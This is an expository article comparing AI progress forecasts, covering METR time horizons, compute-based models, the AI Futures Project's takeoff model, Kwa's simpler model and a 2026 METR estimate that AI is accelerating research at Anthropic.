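*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *Y* is the 50% time horizon.
- *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute.
- *F* is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a horizon.
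- *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to test new algorithms.
- λ is how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Horizon growth then follows from compute growth in four steps, with all growth measured in logs.

1. Let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. The growth of *Y* is γ times the sum of the growth of *A* and the growth of *C*.
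2. Dividing the second equation by *A* makes the growth of *A* proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. When *E* grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value. If *A* grows too slowly, the ratio rises and speeds it up, and if *A* grows too fast, the ratio falls and slows it down. The ratio is constant when the growth of *A* equals λ ÷ β times the growth of *E*.
3. If developers devote constant shares of their research compute to training and to experiments, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate *g*. The growth of *Y* is then γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × *g*.
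4. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. That makes *F* a power law, *Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^γ.

If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The reduction is this large because compute contributes both through training and through the experiments that improve algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save more compute in larger runs, which also ties efficiency to compute, but through a different mechanism.

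### The assumption about researchers

The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AIs improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They say their model holds only until such an acceleration begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human labour barely changes the forecast.

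AI labour could change the forecast a great deal. If compute has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, the appendix's figures imply that research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to offset a halving of compute growth. No company can hire people that fast, but one might be able to expand a workforce of AI systems that fast, if the systems were good enough at research and it had enough chips to run them.

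Two other assumptions matter less. The result shifts somewhat if the shares of compute used for training and experiments change, and algorithmic progress takes some months to respond to a change in compute.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If *F* is a power law, models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when log horizon is plotted against log compute, and every family should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, but also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

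A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. After Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. The slope γ was 0.454, so ten times as much compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

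They do not regard this as decisive, since it covers only two families and the line still seems to bend. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The check also covers only the first of the two equations that the proportional result needs, because comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plans

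For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. To extend the series to 2030, they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported by The Information, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute keeps growing at its past rate until about 2028, after which growth slows.

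In the forecast built from compute growth, AI can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the time-horizon trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches one-month tasks seven years later than on the trend. With diminishing returns, one-week tasks at 50% reliability come seven years later than on the trend instead of two.

An example shows why a slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at 5 hours and the 80% horizon at 1.25 hours, and both double every seven months. After two years, compute growth halves, so each doubling takes 14 months. The target is a work month of 160 hours.

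| Reliability | Doublings needed | No slowdown | With slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 35 months | 46 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 7 | 49 months | 74 months | 25 months |

The first two years are the same in both cases. After that, progress that would have taken one month takes two, so the delay equals the time left on the old schedule when the slowdown began.

### Calendar time against inputs

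Some forecasters reply that calendar time is the better guide unless investment collapses or AI massively speeds up research. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They suspect that a 1990 forecast of chip progress based on the industry's spending would have been poor. In an informal comparison on data up to about 2010, yearly revenue and investment did not fit chip progress well, cumulative investment fitted much better, and calendar years fitted slightly better still.

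They attribute this to opposing effects that roughly cancel out. Better chips help engineers design the next generation, but the remaining problems get harder. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, and extra money does little to speed it up. A model that includes only some of these effects will predict bends in the trend that never appear.

One objection is that if a huge cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow it. Defenders of the calendar trend answer that other effects cancel out a change unless it is very large. But a slowdown that looks moderate in any one year adds up. If compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year and its log growth halves, developers will have about a twentieth of the expected compute after five years. For the trend to continue unchanged, other effects would have to grow by just enough to offset the missing compute.

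Moore's law is also a favourable example. It is famous because the trend held, and chip companies helped sustain it by using it as a target. Investment in chips grew more steadily than investment in AI has.

The chip record also fits Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law also makes cost fall exponentially over time, so the record would follow Moore's law even if time itself had no effect.

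Because of the same problem, the record from 2019 to 2025 cannot settle the dispute about AI. Suppose the horizon and compute both double every seven months. In one model, all of the horizon's growth comes from the passage of time, in another it all comes from compute, and in a third half comes from each. All three fit the past exactly, and their predictions differ only if compute growth changes pace. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon doubles every 7 months in the first model, every 14 in the second and about every 9 in the third. More years of steady growth would make the fitted line more precise but would not help in choosing among the models.

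### What the 2026 data say

The slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI's projections imply for 2028 has not yet happened, so the decisive test between the two forecasts is still to come. However, the time horizon has grown faster than either predicted, reaching a 40-hour week with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Starting from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have reached that length in early 2028, and Whitfill and colleagues' model predicted it about two years later than that.

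Growth in compute does not explain the difference. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the time horizon grows tenfold a year. Since OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, under the proportional model compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's plans for 2025 to 2027 imply compute growth of 3.1 to 3.7 times a year.

One possible cause is that developers shifted compute toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. They initially used little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days measured in January,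 but the tasks have changed, so this is not yet clear evidence of a slowdown.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that the forecast should include this effect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

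Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also cannot account for the faster horizon growth of 2024 and 2025, which falls within the period METR used as its baseline. But if the estimate is right, the equation without researchers is already out of date.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of *F*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that doublings should eventually get easier, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this disagreement a huge weakness of horizon-based forecasts because it can lead to vastly different dates.

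The faster start changes what a compute slowdown would delay. The table starts with a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and projects it forward at three constant growth rates, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks, 50% reliability | One-year tasks, 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | early 2030 |
| 14 months | early 2029 | mid-2033 |

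Even if the doubling time jumped to 14 months immediately, AI would reach one-month tasks about four years before 2033, the date in the compute-based forecast. A slowdown that began in 2028 would probably be too late to delay that milestone much, but it could delay one-year tasks by several years, and high reliability on them by longer.

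## A detailed model of AI research against simpler extrapolations

The time-horizon trend and the forecast based on compute growth both leave out how AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes this feedback in a detailed model with 33 parameters. A simpler model of the same process has eight, and the group itself has also made forecasts with three parameters or by extending a line on a chart. In November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic provided the first serious test of the detailed model.

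### How the AI Futures Model works

The group released the model in December 2025 with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It simulates a leading AI company as a loop:

1. The forecaster enters projections of the company's compute and human workforce.
2. Human and AI coders, together with compute for experiments, determine how much experimental work the company can do.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from each one.
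4. What it learns makes its algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns as good ideas get harder to find.
5. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute. This produces AIs that do more of the coding and have better taste, and the loop returns to step 2.

The model has two main milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all of a company's coding. More exactly, AIs using 5% of the company's compute would get as much coding done alone as its present human coders would without AI. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of the company's AI research, with taste as good as the best human researcher's. It comes later because it needs good judgment as well as coding, so a date for one milestone is little help in judging a forecast for the other.

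The original version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extending the time-horizon trend to a length that the forecaster thought would mean full automation. It then adjusted the trend for slower growth in compute, AI's help with research, and the possibility that doublings get easier.

After full automation, the pace of progress depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, four doublings take 32 months. If each later one instead takes 30% less time, four take 15 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20 months. With the group's median parameters, improvements in taste alone give the slower pattern. The doublings speed up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model.

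The forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The earlier AI 2027 model included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Its forecasters gave this curve a probability of about 40%. It started at 15 minutes (at 80% reliability) with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and Lifland's threshold for full coding automation was a horizon of ten years. Counting a work year as 2,000 hours, that takes 16.3 doublings. The time needed depends heavily on the assumed change in doubling time:

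| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 5% shorter | 4.2 years |
| Same length | 6.1 years |
| 10% longer | 14 years |

These figures leave out any speed-up from AI research assistance.

A computational physicist who examined the code objected that the 10% figure had little evidence behind it and that the model treated it as certain. The curve also reaches infinity after 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. The forecast therefore makes little use of data on AI's current ability. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months.

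The critic also rejected an argument that the trend was steepening. According to the critic, companies now release models sooner after training them, which brings recent release dates forward and makes growth look faster than it is.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and a revised model treated the 10% as uncertain. He disagreed about broader questions of method, and his group still prefers a steepening curve.

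The newer model has the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, says that changing the parameter for how doubling difficulty changes could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that the curve will eventually steepen, but says forecasters have little data on how steep it will be. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, found that replacing his steepening curve with a constant doubling time delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

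### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa built a smaller model that does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

*S*′ = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*))

- *S* is algorithmic efficiency, and *S*′ is how fast it rises.
- *L* is human labour and *C* is compute.
- *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as much human labour.
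- α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, *v* is how quickly the share rises after that, and σ is the sigmoid.

Kwa's ranges put labour's share of the returns, α ÷ (α + ζ), at 0.12 to 0.35 and the total, α + ζ, at 0.8 to 1. The middle values give an α of about 0.21, which makes automation less powerful than it sounds:

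| Share of tasks automated | Human labour per remaining task | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 times |

Compute limits how many experiments the company can run, so a hundredfold increase in labour does not even triple its output.

Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of tasks in January 2026. He also assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that efficiency would initially grow fivefold a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). This milestone differs from both the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. By design, automation never reaches 100% in this model.

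A calculation without any feedback gives nearly the same date. If effective compute keeps growing 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year, and *v* takes its middle value, the share of automated tasks rises from 37.5% to 99% in 5.7 years, or by late 2031. The fastest and slowest values of *v* give about the start of 2029 and mid-2034. In the full model, human hiring and AI's help with research roughly offset diminishing returns and the later slowdown in compute. The date therefore depends mostly on how much extra capability it takes to automate the remaining tasks, and Kwa based his range for that on educated guesses.

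His sensitivity analysis supports this, since only *v* and β change the date much. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He also thinks a backtest is probably impossible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The same problem applies to the larger model.

### What moved the forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is set in the year the team considered most likely, but their median dates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and other team members' medians ranged into the early 2030s.

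The December 2025 model gave much later dates than the earlier model. The group compared the two on a third milestone, the superhuman coder, which is a stricter version of the automated coder. With median parameters and the steepening curve, the forecast date for this milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before full automation | about 2 years |
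| Experimental compute becomes a separate input | about 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| New estimates for other parameters | about 1 year |

The first two changes correct the model itself and account for three of the five years. The old version left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug made it overestimate how much partly automated coding helps. New evidence accounts for much less of the shift. The clearest piece of evidence, slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon, added 0.6 years.

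After that, the dates moved earlier again. The forecasters' medians for the automated coder were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues responded mainly to evidence that time horizons were growing faster. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that judgment alone brings the forecast arrival of an automated coder forward by about six months.

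The August update mostly changed the method. Lifland and colleagues added two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest uplift forecast has three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and assumed that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast arrival date is May 2028.

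The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, while a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. With the same doubling time and threshold, those figures give dates from September 2027 to 2030. The group was encouraged that revenue, uplift and time horizons all led to similar dates. But the three methods could easily share errors, because the same people chose their parameters and they used the same compute projections.

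### Grading AI 2027

The scenario's detailed predictions can also be used to forecast by measuring how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, then adjusting its timeline to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

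Results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software problems, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. There are two figures for the growth of time horizons, 1.04 and 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the group's original graph contained an error. In the first grading, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%.

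Second Thoughts, a website about AI, objected that by the group's own figures, AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario accelerates in 2027 because AI speeds up research, so a constant percentage of the predicted pace cannot show whether that acceleration will begin.

### The November 2026 test

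METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. For their main measurement, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Taking 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration in logs gives the same figure (1.9^0.8 is 1.67). In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

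To speed up progress 1.7-fold, AI would have to make employees far more than 1.7 times as productive. With the middle values in Kwa's equations, human labour on the tasks AI doesn't do would have to increase about twelvefold, so AI would have to do 92% of the work. At the highest α in his ranges, it would have to do 78%.

The group then made new forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher. It extended several simple trends and reran the existing model, keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

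| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' reports of AI's help, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 | February 2027 |

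The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further speed-ups from automation. The simulations that pass the filter also tend to start with better research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the earlier filter had favoured simulations with faster growth.

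Filtering on one surprising result tends to keep simulations that are extreme in several ways. For example, research speeds up after full automation at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all the December 2025 model's simulations. The share is 35% among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most optimistic of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group had not changed the model's parameters, so this shift came almost entirely from new evidence.

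### How strong the evidence is

The 1.7 is a product of two uncertain estimates, the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. The table applies the same calculation to other values:

| Total acceleration | AI causes 80% | AI causes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

METR itself got the 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

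A one-off jump could explain part of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in growth rate, but not a jump followed by faster growth.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to check. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments probably explains some of it. Anthropic redacted key evidence to avoid helping other developers, but METR reports that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

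Filtering the model to match exactly 1.7 ignores this uncertainty. Suppose the August forecast had a median speed-up of 1.25 (an invented figure) and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration is a 90% interval, weighting the forecast and the measurement by their reliability gives a speed-up of about 1.4. That would still be a large revision, but the simulations that match it would be less extreme than those that match 1.7.

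Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress on real work. Naam estimates that at 80% reliability, the time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research tasks.

Outside forecasters disagree about how much to revise their predicted dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon beat experts in every other field, where collecting data may be the bottleneck.

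### Did detail fail, or one parameter?

The miss is not good evidence that simpler models are better. Kwa's model, which has eight parameters, would have missed the result too. If it is run forward from January to November 2026 on the same constant-growth assumption as before, with its middle values, the share of automated tasks rises to 56% and AI speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.2. The factor exceeds 1.7 only if the starting share, the speed of automation and the returns to labour all take their most favourable values. The simple trend lines in the November update cannot settle the question either, because the group drew them after seeing METR's report.

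The parameter behind the 2028-to-2049 range is not an obvious cause of the error. It controls how time horizons grow, but by August the group preferred to use coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. The test was also about how much AI was already helping, not when full automation would arrive.

A more likely cause is the relationship between AI's abilities and the speed of research. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the capabilities index must recently have added more to research speed than it used to. They considered changes to the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AIs close to the automated-coder level. The inputs may also have been out of date, since the August model still used projections of compute and staff from the previous December.

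The largest change in the December 2025 revision concerned the same relationship. The group lowered its estimate of AI's help before full automation and made its forecast dates about two years later. The earlier model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns, and it also contained the bug. But if other parts of the model underestimated AI's help, these two errors had partly offset that underestimate, and correcting only them would have made the forecast worse.

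Modelling the steps separately exposed this error within three months, because the model gave a probability for AI's current speed-up as well as a date for a distant milestone. The filtered model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, February 2027, is also close enough to check soon, although half of its simulations reach that milestone later.
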